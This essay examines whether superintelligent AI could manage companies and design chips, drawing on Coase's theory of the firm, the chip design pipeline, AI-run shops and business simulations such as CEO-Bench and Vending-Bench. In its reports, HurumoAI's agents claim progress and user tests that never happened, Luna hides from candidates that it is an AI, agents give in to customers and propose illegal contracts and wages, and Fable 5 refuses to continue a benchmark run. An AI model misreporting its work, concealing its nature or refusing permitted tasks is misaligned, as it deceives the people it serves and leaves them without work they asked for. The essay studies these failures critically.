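# Whether a superintelligent AI could run companies and design chips, and what an economic takeover by AI firms would look like

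## What the question asks and how firms and chips are made

Superintelligence is AI that does better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including management and engineering. If an AI lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) built such a system, it could plausibly run companies better than today's executives and design better computer chips than today's engineers. The firms that owned this AI might then come to dominate the economy. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

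The best-known statement of the first link comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, he said that a superintelligence would at some point in its development be capable of doing "a better job being the CEO of a major company than ...". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he thought early versions of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, but granted that this was an extraordinary claim and could be wrong. Altman's company sells AI, and his speech offered little evidence for the forecast beyond the recent pace of progress.

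Altman had said similar things before. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* quotes his earlier remark, "Shame on me", about another big company getting an AI chief executive before OpenAI does. *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he told Forbes he eventually wants to hand OpenAI's leadership to an AI. By November his emphasis had moved. In an interview covered in EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he called giving AI control a "terrible idea". The two positions are compatible if the AI chief executive answers to people who can overrule it, though people might not often overrule a manager they knew to be better than themselves.

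In the same sentence Altman said that a superintelligence could also do better research than the best scientists. Both claims are about ability, and neither deals with who would profit. The larger claim needs answers to four questions:

- Can AI manage a company better than people do?
- Can it design better chips than Nvidia and the other leading designers? Chips matter more here than most products, because AI runs on them, and better chips make more AI affordable.
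- If it can do these things, who keeps the profits?
- Would those profits, or the position they buy, add up to dominance?

Even if we knew how well an AI could run companies, we would know very little about who would profit from it. Suppose five labs each sold an equally brilliant AI manager. Competition would push the price down towards the cost of running it, and most of the gain would go to the companies that used it and to their customers. To keep the gain, a lab would need market power, meaning the ability to hold its price above cost without losing customers to rivals.

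### Three meanings of an economic takeover

People who talk about AI firms "taking over the economy" can mean at least three different things.

The mildest is that AI firms lead the stock market. This has already happened, but a firm's rank by market value has little to do with its share of production. On 1 October 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, was worth $5.58 trillion, about $780 billion more than Apple, according to finanzen.at's *Think Apple Had No Business Surpassing Nvidia in Market Cap?* (2026). Its revenue for the quarter then under way was $115.8 billion, or about $460 billion at an annual rate. The United States produces a little over $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so Nvidia's sales equalled about 1.5% of that. This overstates Nvidia's share, because gross domestic product counts only the value a firm adds to what it buys from others. Nvidia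 reported a gross margin of 75% for the previous quarter, so the goods it sold cost it a quarter of its revenue. Subtracting that cost leaves about 1% of American output.

The gap arises because a share price reflects the profits investors expect for years ahead, while output measures one year's production. Nvidia's October value was about 23 times its latest quarterly profit, annualized. Expectations can also change quickly. By 20 November the company had lost about 41% of its peak value and was the country's fourth most valuable company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Falls Behind Alphabet, Loses $2.3 Trillion In Market Value*, even though its latest quarterly revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier. Apple, which investors regard as less exposed to AI, was back in first place, as CNA's *Nvidia's share slide knocks it below Alphabet in valuation* noted.

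A much stronger meaning is that AI firms earn most of the economy's income. Workers' pay makes up more than half of the income in a rich country, and the profits of all American corporations total well under a fifth of US income. AI firms could therefore take every other company's profit and still earn far less than half. To earn more than half, they would have to collect a large part of what employers now pay in wages. That would require AI to do most of the work that people do now, at prices that leave its owners a large profit.

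In the third sense, people no longer control how the economy is run. Whoever makes the decisions may not be whoever earns the income. One company might take most of the income while its human shareholders and directors stayed firmly in charge. Or ordinary pension funds might own thousands of AI-run companies (companies whose management decisions AI makes, regardless of who owns them or does the physical work), with no person able to follow or correct what those companies do. OpenAI has warned against both kinds of outcome. Its *Introducing AI Futures* holds that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy. An essay described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) adds that a system far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning that it pursues exactly the goals its makers intended.

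### What managers do, and why there are firms to manage

Managers decide where a company's money and people go. To do that well they need information, much of it held by subordinates, customers and suppliers who may have reasons to distort it. They also set incentives, which can easily have the wrong effect. For example, a sales team with bonuses for volume will sell at a loss if nobody stops it. Managers answer to the owners, usually through a board of directors that can dismiss them.

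In November 2026, the value investors place on this work became unusually visible. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. The shares rose 31% that day, adding $952 billion to the company's value, a record for an American company according to Habertürk's *952 milyar dolarlık geri dönüş* (2026). Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, interpreted the rise as the market's valuation of Huang himself.

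That reading is probably too generous. The whole market rose sharply the same day, and some of the gain must have reflected relief that a confused fortnight was over. About a third of the gain had disappeared by 3 December. It is also unclear what investors were paying for. City News Service's *Nvidia Surges 31% as Huang Returns, Promises to Be a Better CEO* describes cheering employees and a public appeal by President Trump for Huang's return. Loyalty and political standing are part of what a chief executive brings, and an AI with excellent judgement would not automatically have either.

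Economists had long taught that prices coordinate an economy without anybody in charge. As a student, the British economist Ronald Coase noticed that this left management with nothing to do, which raised the question of why companies, and therefore managers, exist. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991), he recalled a second puzzle. Lenin had said that the Soviet economy would run as one big factory. Many Western economists thought this impossible, yet the West already had some very large factories that ran on orders from above.

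Coase's answer, in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), is that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect what arrives and settle disputes. Economists now call these transaction costs. A firm avoids many of them by replacing a series of separate bargains with one employment contract, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. The contract leaves the details open because the employer cannot know in advance what will need doing. Coase observed that a worker who moves from one department to another does so because of an order, not a change in prices.

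Coase argued that even if giving orders costs less than bargaining, one firm doesn't take over all production because the cost of organising rises as a firm grows. Managers make more mistakes and put people and equipment to worse uses, especially when the work is varied, spread over many places or subject to sudden price changes. A firm therefore expands until handling one more activity itself costs as much as buying it on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to handle it.

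Coase predicted from this that better management techniques would tend to make firms larger. He added in a footnote that most inventions also lower the cost of using markets, so firms would shrink if the telephone, for example, reduced the cost of bargaining more than the cost of supervision. AI could plausibly make firms larger or smaller, since it can supervise staff and draft contracts.

Coase also disagreed with Frank Knight, an American economist, about why firms exist, and their disagreement matters for who would profit from AI. Knight argued that firms exist because of uncertainty. Somebody has to guess what customers will want, and the people with the best judgement end up directing everyone else. Coase replied that people with good judgement don't have to run a company, because they can sell advice instead. Similarly, an AI lab could found companies and let its model manage them,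 or it could rent the model to the managers of existing companies. The profit would go to very different owners in each case.

### How a chip is made

A large processor takes roughly two and a half to four years to go from first plans to volume sales. Companies rarely publish their schedules, so the times below are rules of thumb for conventional engineering on the most advanced chips. Many of the stages overlap.

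| Stage | Who does most of it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google | 6–12 months |
| Writing the RTL | Chip designers, with some blocks bought in | 6–12 months |
| Verification | Chip designers, using EDA software | 12–24 months, alongside the RTL and layout |
| Layout | Chip designers or contractors, using EDA software | 6–12 months |
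| Tape-out and mask-making | Chip designers and the foundry | Several weeks |
| Manufacture | Foundries such as TSMC, with machines from ASML and others | 3–5 months |
| Packaging with memory | TSMC and packaging firms, with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 1–2 months |
| Testing first silicon | Chip designers | 6–12 months |

The specification sets out what the chip must do, how fast, on how much power and at what cost. To write one for an AI chip, the designers have to guess which models their customers will be running three years later. Architects then divide the chip into blocks, such as arithmetic units, on-chip memory and links to other chips, and decide how much of each to include. Doubling the arithmetic units, for instance, gains nothing if the memory cannot deliver numbers fast enough to keep them busy. The architects test their choices on a software model of the chip.

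Engineers next describe the circuits in code at the register-transfer level, or RTL. Registers are small circuits that store values and take in new ones at each tick of the chip's clock, and the code specifies how each new value depends on the old ones. On a chip running at two billion ticks a second, a signal has half a billionth of a second to get through all the logic between one register and the next.

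Verification means checking, before manufacture, that the design does what its specification says. Teams can't try every case, because a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Instead, they simulate chosen and random cases, run real software on machines that imitate the chip, and prove some properties mathematically. Errors they miss can be expensive. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong because a few entries were missing from a lookup table, and Intel took a $475 million charge.

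Engineers lay out the chip with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns the code into a physical arrangement of transistors and wires and checks the result. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply most of this software. Engineers judge the layout by power, performance and area (PPA), and improving one usually worsens another. The power a circuit uses in switching grows with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, so raising clock speed and voltage by 10% each increases that power by about 33%. Area matters because fewer large chips fit on each silicon wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect.

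Tape-out is when a chip's designers send the finished design to the manufacturer. Until then the whole chip exists as files, and better or faster thinking could in principle speed up nearly all of the work. After tape-out, the pace depends on machines and materials.

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry makes a set of masks, the patterned plates that carry the design, and then builds up the circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer in many hundreds of steps. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that can print with it. These machines are a bottleneck, an input that nobody can quickly expand or replace and that limits total output however cheap everything else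 becomes. Memory can also be a bottleneck, because an AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory mounted beside the processor, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make them in large volumes.

The AI labs have begun to enter this chain by designing chips. OpenAI has a chip team, and in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Altman said the team feels more like the company's researchers than like a chip company. He did not know whether this would be a good sign.

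When the first chips come back, the designers run software on them to find faults that simulation missed. They can work around some of these in software. Fixing others requires new masks for the wiring layers, which the foundry can use on half-finished wafers it has held back. If the fault is in the transistors, the foundry has to start again from bare silicon, and the designers wait another three to five months to find out whether the fix worked.

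## AI agents that run real shops and small businesses

Since 2025, Anthropic and the San Francisco startup Andon Labs have been putting AI in charge of very small businesses to test whether it can manage a company. Andon Labs also makes Vending-Bench, a test in which AI runs a simulated company. In each case the manager is an agent, an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own to reach a goal. In the real shops, the tools have included email, web search and stock records, and the goal has been to make a profit.

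Real shops expose an agent to things that simulations tend to leave out, such as customers who lie and staff who oversleep. But the evidence from these shops is still fairly weak, because there are only a few of them, people often step in, and the owners usually change the AI model partway through.

### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over chat, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Anthropic's employees talked Claudius into discounts and free items, and it sold them tungsten cubes, a novelty item, for much less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an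 end to discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the other agents the company was running at the time had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff, and that the agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius received software to track customers and orders, a web browser to compare suppliers, and a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before placing an order. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts and other merchandise.

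Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved roughly nine in ten of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, refusing just over a hundred. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so Cash shared most of Claudius's blind spots.

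The business did become profitable, and weeks with a negative margin were rare by the end. Anthropic credits much of this to a procedure that required Claudius to look up the real price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were realistic. Clothius helped too, since many of its products sold at a decent margin and Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. Some of the improvement had nothing to do with AI, because Anthropic's employees were getting tired of haggling. The company changed the model, the tools and the instructions at overlapping times, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

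Making a profit on these terms is also easier than in an ordinary shop, because a fridge in an office lunchroom needs no lease and has customers who walk past it every day. Even with these advantages, the agents needed a lot of human help and remained easy to fool. Cash was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 American law forbids, until an employee mentioned the law. Claudius offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee named Mihir was now the chief executive. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system, the reporters found many ways to get things for free.

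Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes come from training models to be helpful, which leads them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

### Andon Market's accounts

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop on Union Street in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the shop's name, stock, prices and opening hours, and found painters on Yelp and directed them by phone. The shop sells candles, books, games, chocolate and art prints.

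Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. The founders planned from the start to switch to better models as they appeared, they told KTVU in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By the summer, Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8. In the KTVU broadcast, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

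NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that the AI-run shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, a drop of about $38,800. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* describes the shop as "down $62k" after four months, but that figure is close to the remaining balance, so somebody probably mistook what was left for what was lost.

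This is not the same as the shop's loss, because the account doesn't seem to cover all of the shop's costs. Sales over the period came to about $20,000. If that money went into the account, about $59,000 must have gone out. Five months of rent come to $37,500, and running the AI cost about $20,000. Those two bills would leave some $1,300 for five months of wages, stock, painters and furniture, which is far too little. So Andon Labs must be paying at least one of the large bills from other funds, though it is hard to tell which. Andon Labs signed the lease and legally employs the staff, so it owes both the rent and the wages in any case. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that people at the company sort out an employee's pay when Luna cancels a shift.

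A rough estimate of the full loss has to include all costs, no matter who paid them. Luna told Sherwood News that its margins were 28% on a tungsten cube and often 30% to 40% on tea and chocolate, so 35% is a reasonable, slightly generous average. The table assumes that one person works in the shop eight hours a day at $20 an hour, close to the city's minimum wage.

| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
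| Gross profit on sales | +$7,000 | $20,000 of sales at a 35% margin |
| Rent | −$37,500 | Five months at $7,500 |
| Running the AI | −$20,000 | Reported cost |
| Wages | −$20,000 | About 18 weeks of opening |
| Result | −$70,500 | Before furniture, decoration, permits and payroll taxes |

By accident, the mistaken figure of $62,000 may be closer to the true cost of the shop than the correct change in the balance.

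The AI bill was about as large as the shop's sales and nearly three times its gross profit. Luna ran on Claude, so much of that money presumably went to Anthropic. An AI lab can therefore earn money from a company that its model runs at a loss, as long as somebody covers the loss. At about $4,000 a month, Luna wasn't a very cheap manager, although the price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall quickly.

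### Hiring, and one firing

Luna advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired three people. It did not always tell candidates that it was an AI. One candidate apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face, and Luna replied that it didn't have one. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) raised the question of why Luna had set different hourly wages. Andon Labs guarantees everyone's pay, so a bad decision by Luna can't by itself take away anyone's livelihood.

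Luna was a lenient boss. It and Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, approved all 26 requests for time off they received, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) reports that seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the store closed. Luna also let an employee who was saving for a car work every day in May, which may have broken California labour law. Luna later commented that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one".

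One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Six days before hiring this person, Luna had written a handbook that allowed a written warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and shorter hours or dismissal for further lateness. The handbook then dropped out of the agent's working memory, and Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals. It answered one message announcing a late start with "no problem at all", according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* On a Sunday when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late.

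Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit", The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports. Luna found the rules and proposed a verbal warning because it saw no earlier formal step on file. The researchers replied that there had already been formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna then reviewed the whole record, which also included private purchases on the company card and leaving the shop unattended. It recommended dismissal, or alternatively a final warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

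Newspapers presented this as the first time an AI had fired a human. Andon Labs says the same, as far as it knows, but admits that it had to remind Luna to act. The company's question was leading, and an employee who hears that the owners have doubts about a colleague will usually infer what they want. The episode does show that the agent could weigh a long personnel record sensibly once it was told to look. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human manager would have acted much earlier.

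To test how much the decision depended on the model, Andon Labs replayed it with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs gave no reason for the difference. More capable models generally chose dismissal more consistently. In an additional test, the much older GPT-4o fired the employee in only 20% of runs. Three runs per model is a small sample, since a model that would choose dismissal 80% of the time has about an even chance of doing so three times in a row. The replay also seems to have tested only the verdict, whereas the larger failure in the shop was that Luna did not open the case for weeks.

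The search for a replacement went worse. TechFeed's summary describes an applicant with several warning signs, including frequent job changes, which the models took as evidence of broad experience. All 21 replays recommended hiring. After Andon Labs reminded the models of the trouble with the previous employee, 18 of the 21 wanted to check references first. Luna could not reach any of the referees, gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway, and again recommended hiring, as did 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference check, and the applicant didn't get the job. A stronger model therefore seems to be better at deciding when to fire someone, but not yet at being sceptical of applicants, which is a large part of hiring well.

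### Which failures a better model would fix

Forgetting the handbook is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. With a calendar reminder to compare the time sheets with the attendance policy every Monday, Luna would have caught the lateness within about two weeks. Project Vend improved for much the same reason once Claudius had a checklist. But somebody has to notice what needs a checklist, and that is part of a manager's job.

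Leniency comes from training, so labs can change it. LobsterBlog reports that in a set of dilemmas that put employees' interests against the shop's, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 sided with employees 63% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. Petersson told TIME that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless in following goals, and that people may not want to live in a world where such models can fire them.

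Some of the mistakes look more like a lack of common sense about physical things. At the Stockholm café, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. When the staff explained this, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, also quotes Andon Labs on the 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes that Mona bought for fresh sandwiches. But Mona recruited its own baristas, and Fortune (2026) reports that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. By mid-May the café had spent most of a budget of about $21,000 and sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink.

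Weak demand is a different problem. Andon Market was open for about 126 days up to mid-August, so its sales averaged about $160 a day. Rent comes to about $250 a day, and one shop assistant on the assumptions above costs another $160. At a 35% margin, the shop would need sales of about $1,170 a day to cover those two costs, more than seven times what it took. A human manager would need the same sales to cover them, plus more to cover a salary. Luna estimated that the shop would break even at about $500 a day in sales, according to bzh.life. That would bring in about $175 of gross profit, which is less than the rent, so the estimate either left the rent out or was wrong.

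The shop's problems came partly from Luna's decisions, not just the location. Andon Labs signed the lease, but Luna decided what to sell. It bought a thousand toilet seat covers and listed them as merchandise, spent $700 on prints of its own art, and often reordered products that weren't selling. The shop had no window displays. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers and nothing useful in it. An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires in *the first human fired by ai* (2026) called Luna "a damn near non-entity" as a boss. Its failure to make the shop profitable bothered him more than the firing of his former colleague.

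Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, doubts that the shop has any clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs. If that is right, its losses are partly advertising spending. Publicity also distorts the sales figures, since some customers come only because an AI is in charge. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website under the name of its AI agent, Luna, acknowledges this and predicts that curiosity won't sustain a three-year lease.

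Nobody has given a human manager the same money, lease and staff, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to Luna. An experienced shopkeeper would surely have chosen better stock, but might also have decided that the rent was too high to open a gift shop there. Luna's instructions didn't include the option of not opening.

Agents have also struggled to run software companies, which don't need a shop or shelves of stock. In 2025 the American journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI and staffed it almost entirely with agents, including its chief executive and head of technology. He built them on Lindy, a commercial platform for making agents. By his account in *Wired* and on his podcast *Shell Game*, the agents reported progress and user tests that had never happened. They did little unless he prompted them, and once he had, they were hard to stop. When he joked about a company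 outing, they discussed it for so long that they used up the credit he had paid for. They eventually produced a working prototype after he limited how often each agent could speak in a meeting and got help from a human programmer.

Skyfall AI, another startup, has proposed a test in which it would buy an existing business for up to $1 million, put AI in charge and try to double the revenue within six months. It is unclear whether it has bought one yet. An existing business would already have regular customers, which would deal with the problem of demand. It would also have years of accounts, so the AI's results could be compared with the previous owner's, a baseline that Andon Market lacks. But revenue is a poor target, because an agent with Claudius's early habits could double it fairly easily by selling everything below cost.

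## AI agents that run simulated companies

A simulation allows the comparison that Andon Market lacks, because any number of managers can run the same company from the same starting point. But its designers have to decide in advance how customers, suppliers and rivals behave, so an agent may do well only because it suits those rules.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), by three Princeton researchers, is one of the most detailed simulations so far. An agent spends 500 simulated days running NovaMind, a fictional startup that sells AI software by subscription. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's score is the cash left on the last day, but if the balance falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends.

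### How CEO-Bench works

The agent makes its decisions once per simulated week. It has 34 tools for setting prices, buying advertising, funding development and customer support, renting computing capacity and negotiating with large clients. It uses them by writing short programs, and it can search a database of 19 tables that record orders, payments, complaints and so on.

The customers fall into 26 groups, some of which the agent can find only by paying for market research. Each customer has a budget and requires higher quality at higher prices. It buys when the quality it perceives meets that requirement. The agent can't see the perceived or required quality, so it has to infer both from cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network.

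The gap between perceived and required quality also changes how satisfied each customer is. The simulator updates satisfaction every day:

satisfaction today = λ × satisfaction yesterday + (1 − λ) × today's gap

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes opinions change more slowly. If λ were 0.9, satisfaction would have moved only about halfway to its new level a week after the service got worse. An agent that waits for complaints therefore reacts late. By then the company's reputation may have suffered too. The simulator multiplies the new customers from advertising and referrals by reputation, so if reputation halves, each advertising dollar brings in half as many customers.

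Development improves the product, but with diminishing returns. Quality rises with the logarithm of spending, so doubling the development budget for one customer group from $5,000 to $10,000 a day produces only about 58% more improvement. Every so often, a competitor's launch raises customers' expectations, which can cancel 20% to 50% of NovaMind's general improvements if those are large. Competitors find it harder to copy improvements aimed at a single group. When the researchers removed the competitor, the task became much easier.

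NovaMind pays its costs immediately but collects revenue only on billing days, so a good plan can look bad for weeks. In the best run by Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, the balance fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as the agent spent on growth, but ended at $12.6 million.

### Losing to a fixed rule

No other agent has done better in the current results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $2.4 million, while every other model finished below the $1 million it started with. But a simple program with no AI, which follows a fixed rule for all 500 days, made $15.8 million.

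The agents had looked far stronger in June 2026, as The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* reported at the time.

| Manager | Best run, June 2026 figures | Best run, current figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | $15.8 million |
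| Estimated ceiling | $2.2 billion | $2.2 billion |

It isn't clear why the scores dropped. Chance is unlikely to be the reason, since Fable 5's score fell by 73% and Opus 4.8's by 91%. GPT-5.5, which made $21.3 million in June, is no longer among the profitable models either. The rule scored the same both times, so unless the researchers reused its old score, they probably didn't make the whole market harsher. A change to the agents' instructions or software would explain the drop better, as would a change to something the rule never uses, such as discounts, market research or negotiations with large clients.

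Fable 5's June score also partly reflects work by Opus 4.8, which sometimes stepped in when Fable 5 refused a request in two of the three runs. Chen and colleagues note that the other run stopped because Fable 5 refused to continue.

Whatever the reason, within months the best agent went from beating the rule threefold to losing to it on nominally the same test. It is therefore risky to conclude much from which one is ahead.

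The rule is less simple than it sounds. It charges $12, $25 and $55 for NovaMind's three plans and never changes these prices. It sells to one customer group, spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and $750 a day on advertising to it, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. The researchers chose these settings by trying 24 combinations over the full 500 days and keeping the best, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events) that they used for the agents. The rule also advertises on the channel that the simulator's own table lists as the best for that group, while the agents had to work out the best channel from sales data.

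So the agents lost to a plan that people chose with hindsight and inside knowledge of the market, neither of which an ordinary manager would have. A fairer test would run the winning settings on several new seeds to see whether they still made $15.8 million.

The scoring also makes the agents look better than they are, because it takes each model's best run out of three, whereas an investor handing a company to an agent would get only one. Suppose a model builds a profitable company a third of the time and otherwise goes bankrupt. It will succeed at least once in three runs about 70% of the time, and a ranking by best run will leave out the bankruptcies. GPT-5.5's results in June were similar, with one run at $21.3 million and two bankruptcies.

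The estimated ceiling of $2.2 billion needs even more caution. The researchers calculated that all 26 groups would pay a total of $6.69 billion if NovaMind kept every customer at the highest price they would accept. They subtracted $2.16 billion in costs and multiplied the remainder by 0.49 to allow for delays, lost customers and difficult negotiations. But NovaMind could not have paid for the plan behind this estimate. General development alone costs $40,000 a day, which would use up the starting $1 million in 25 days. The plan also starts all ten sizes of research project on the first day, at a total cost of $9.2 million. The researchers describe the figure as a rough estimate of headroom, not a workable strategy. The true limit could be far lower, although it must be at least $15.8 million.

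Final cash is also an odd measure of how well someone has run a company. In its best June run, Opus 4.8 gained customers quickly, then cut spending and collected what revenue it could. It finished with $27.8 million but had lost all its customers well before the end. This strategy was reasonable in the simulation because nothing after day 500 counts, but the owners of a real software company would be alarmed to have no customers left.

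### What the better agents did

The researchers compared the two strongest models in their first set of runs, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the rest, and one difference was in how they advertised. NovaMind can advertise through five channels, so an agent that chose at random would put about 20% of its budget into the best channel for each customer group. Most models put in less than that, perhaps because they trusted their assumptions about where to find those customers. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 put in a larger share, which suggests that they checked the sales records.

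They also forecast better. Each week the agent had to predict its cash balance four weeks ahead, and in the first month Opus 4.8 made the smallest errors on average. By day 77 of its best run, it had written a small simulation of its own company, with separate forecasts for disaster, a poor year and better outcomes. GPT-5.5 searched its past negotiations to work out what prices large clients would accept.

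The two leaders spent almost 90% of their development money on improvements for particular customer groups. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, spent 10%, and the remaining models averaged 43%. Under the simulator's rules, rivals copy general improvements more easily, so targeted spending was the right choice.

Other measures are weaker. To judge how quickly an agent noticed a rival, the researchers checked when the word "competitor" first appeared in its files. They judged how much it planned partly by how often it wrote "if". GPT-5.5 had nearly all the good habits and still went bankrupt in two runs out of three, so the habits did not make a model reliable.

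Claude Opus 4.7 survived all 500 days in every run, but it responded to setbacks by cutting spending and never finished with more than $390,000. Grok 4.20 never got past day 37.

The software around a model also made a large difference. The researchers first tried two open-source programs, but these didn't manage the agents' memory well enough for a 500-day run, so they wrote a minimal program that lets the agent run commands and edit files. At the start of each simulated week, the program erases the record of earlier actions and leaves the agent only its instructions and a memory file the agent wrote. When the researchers instead ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, both models took fewer actions and earned less money. The researchers suspect this was because the tools' built-in instructions are meant for programming.

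More activity isn't always better, however. In the first set of runs, the Chinese model GLM 5.1 took about 51 turns per simulated week and went bankrupt every time, while Opus 4.8 took about 11 and never did. More likely, the coding tools lead a capable model to stop before it has looked at everything it needs. If so, a company could get noticeably better management from the same model just by changing the software around it, and published scores may understate what current models can do. The labs have also released stronger models since these runs, which may well have overtaken the rule.

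Opus 4.8's best run in the first set cost $213 in model fees for 500 days of managing NovaMind, whereas Luna cost Andon Market about $4,000 a month. Luna had far more to do because it dealt with staff, customers and suppliers all day.

Much of that work has no counterpart in CEO-Bench. NovaMind has no employees, and a formula converts development spending into quality. A real chief executive has to get the same improvement out of engineers who may be late, mistaken or about to resign. The product is a single quality score, so an agent can't invent something that customers didn't know they wanted. CEO-Bench also leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance to keep the runs affordable. *YC-Bench*, a similar simulation that lasts one year, includes employees and a growing payroll, along with clients who try to take advantage of the company. It tests 12 models on three random seeds each,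 which guards better against a lucky market than CEO-Bench's single seed.

### Vending machines and price-fixing

Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, is a simpler test. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and keeping the machine stocked. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the additions to the original version, including dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average balance over five runs, which is a better guide to reliability than the best of three runs.

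Fable 5 finished with about $5,700 on average. Andon Labs estimates in *Evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026) that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000, which would require finding the most profitable products, bargaining hard and always holding the right stock. According to the same post, GPT-5.1, an older model, paid fraudulent suppliers before receiving any goods and bought cans of soda at very high prices. Claudius made similar beginner's mistakes in Anthropic's lunchroom.

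Growth in Vending-Bench is fairly steady once an agent has found decent suppliers, because the sales from each restocking soon pay for the next. CEO-Bench requires large investments that pay back much later. According to The Decoder, the Princeton team also objects that an AI model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench and may give an agent better terms in return for promises that no real supplier would believe. An agent could therefore score well partly by persuading another AI.

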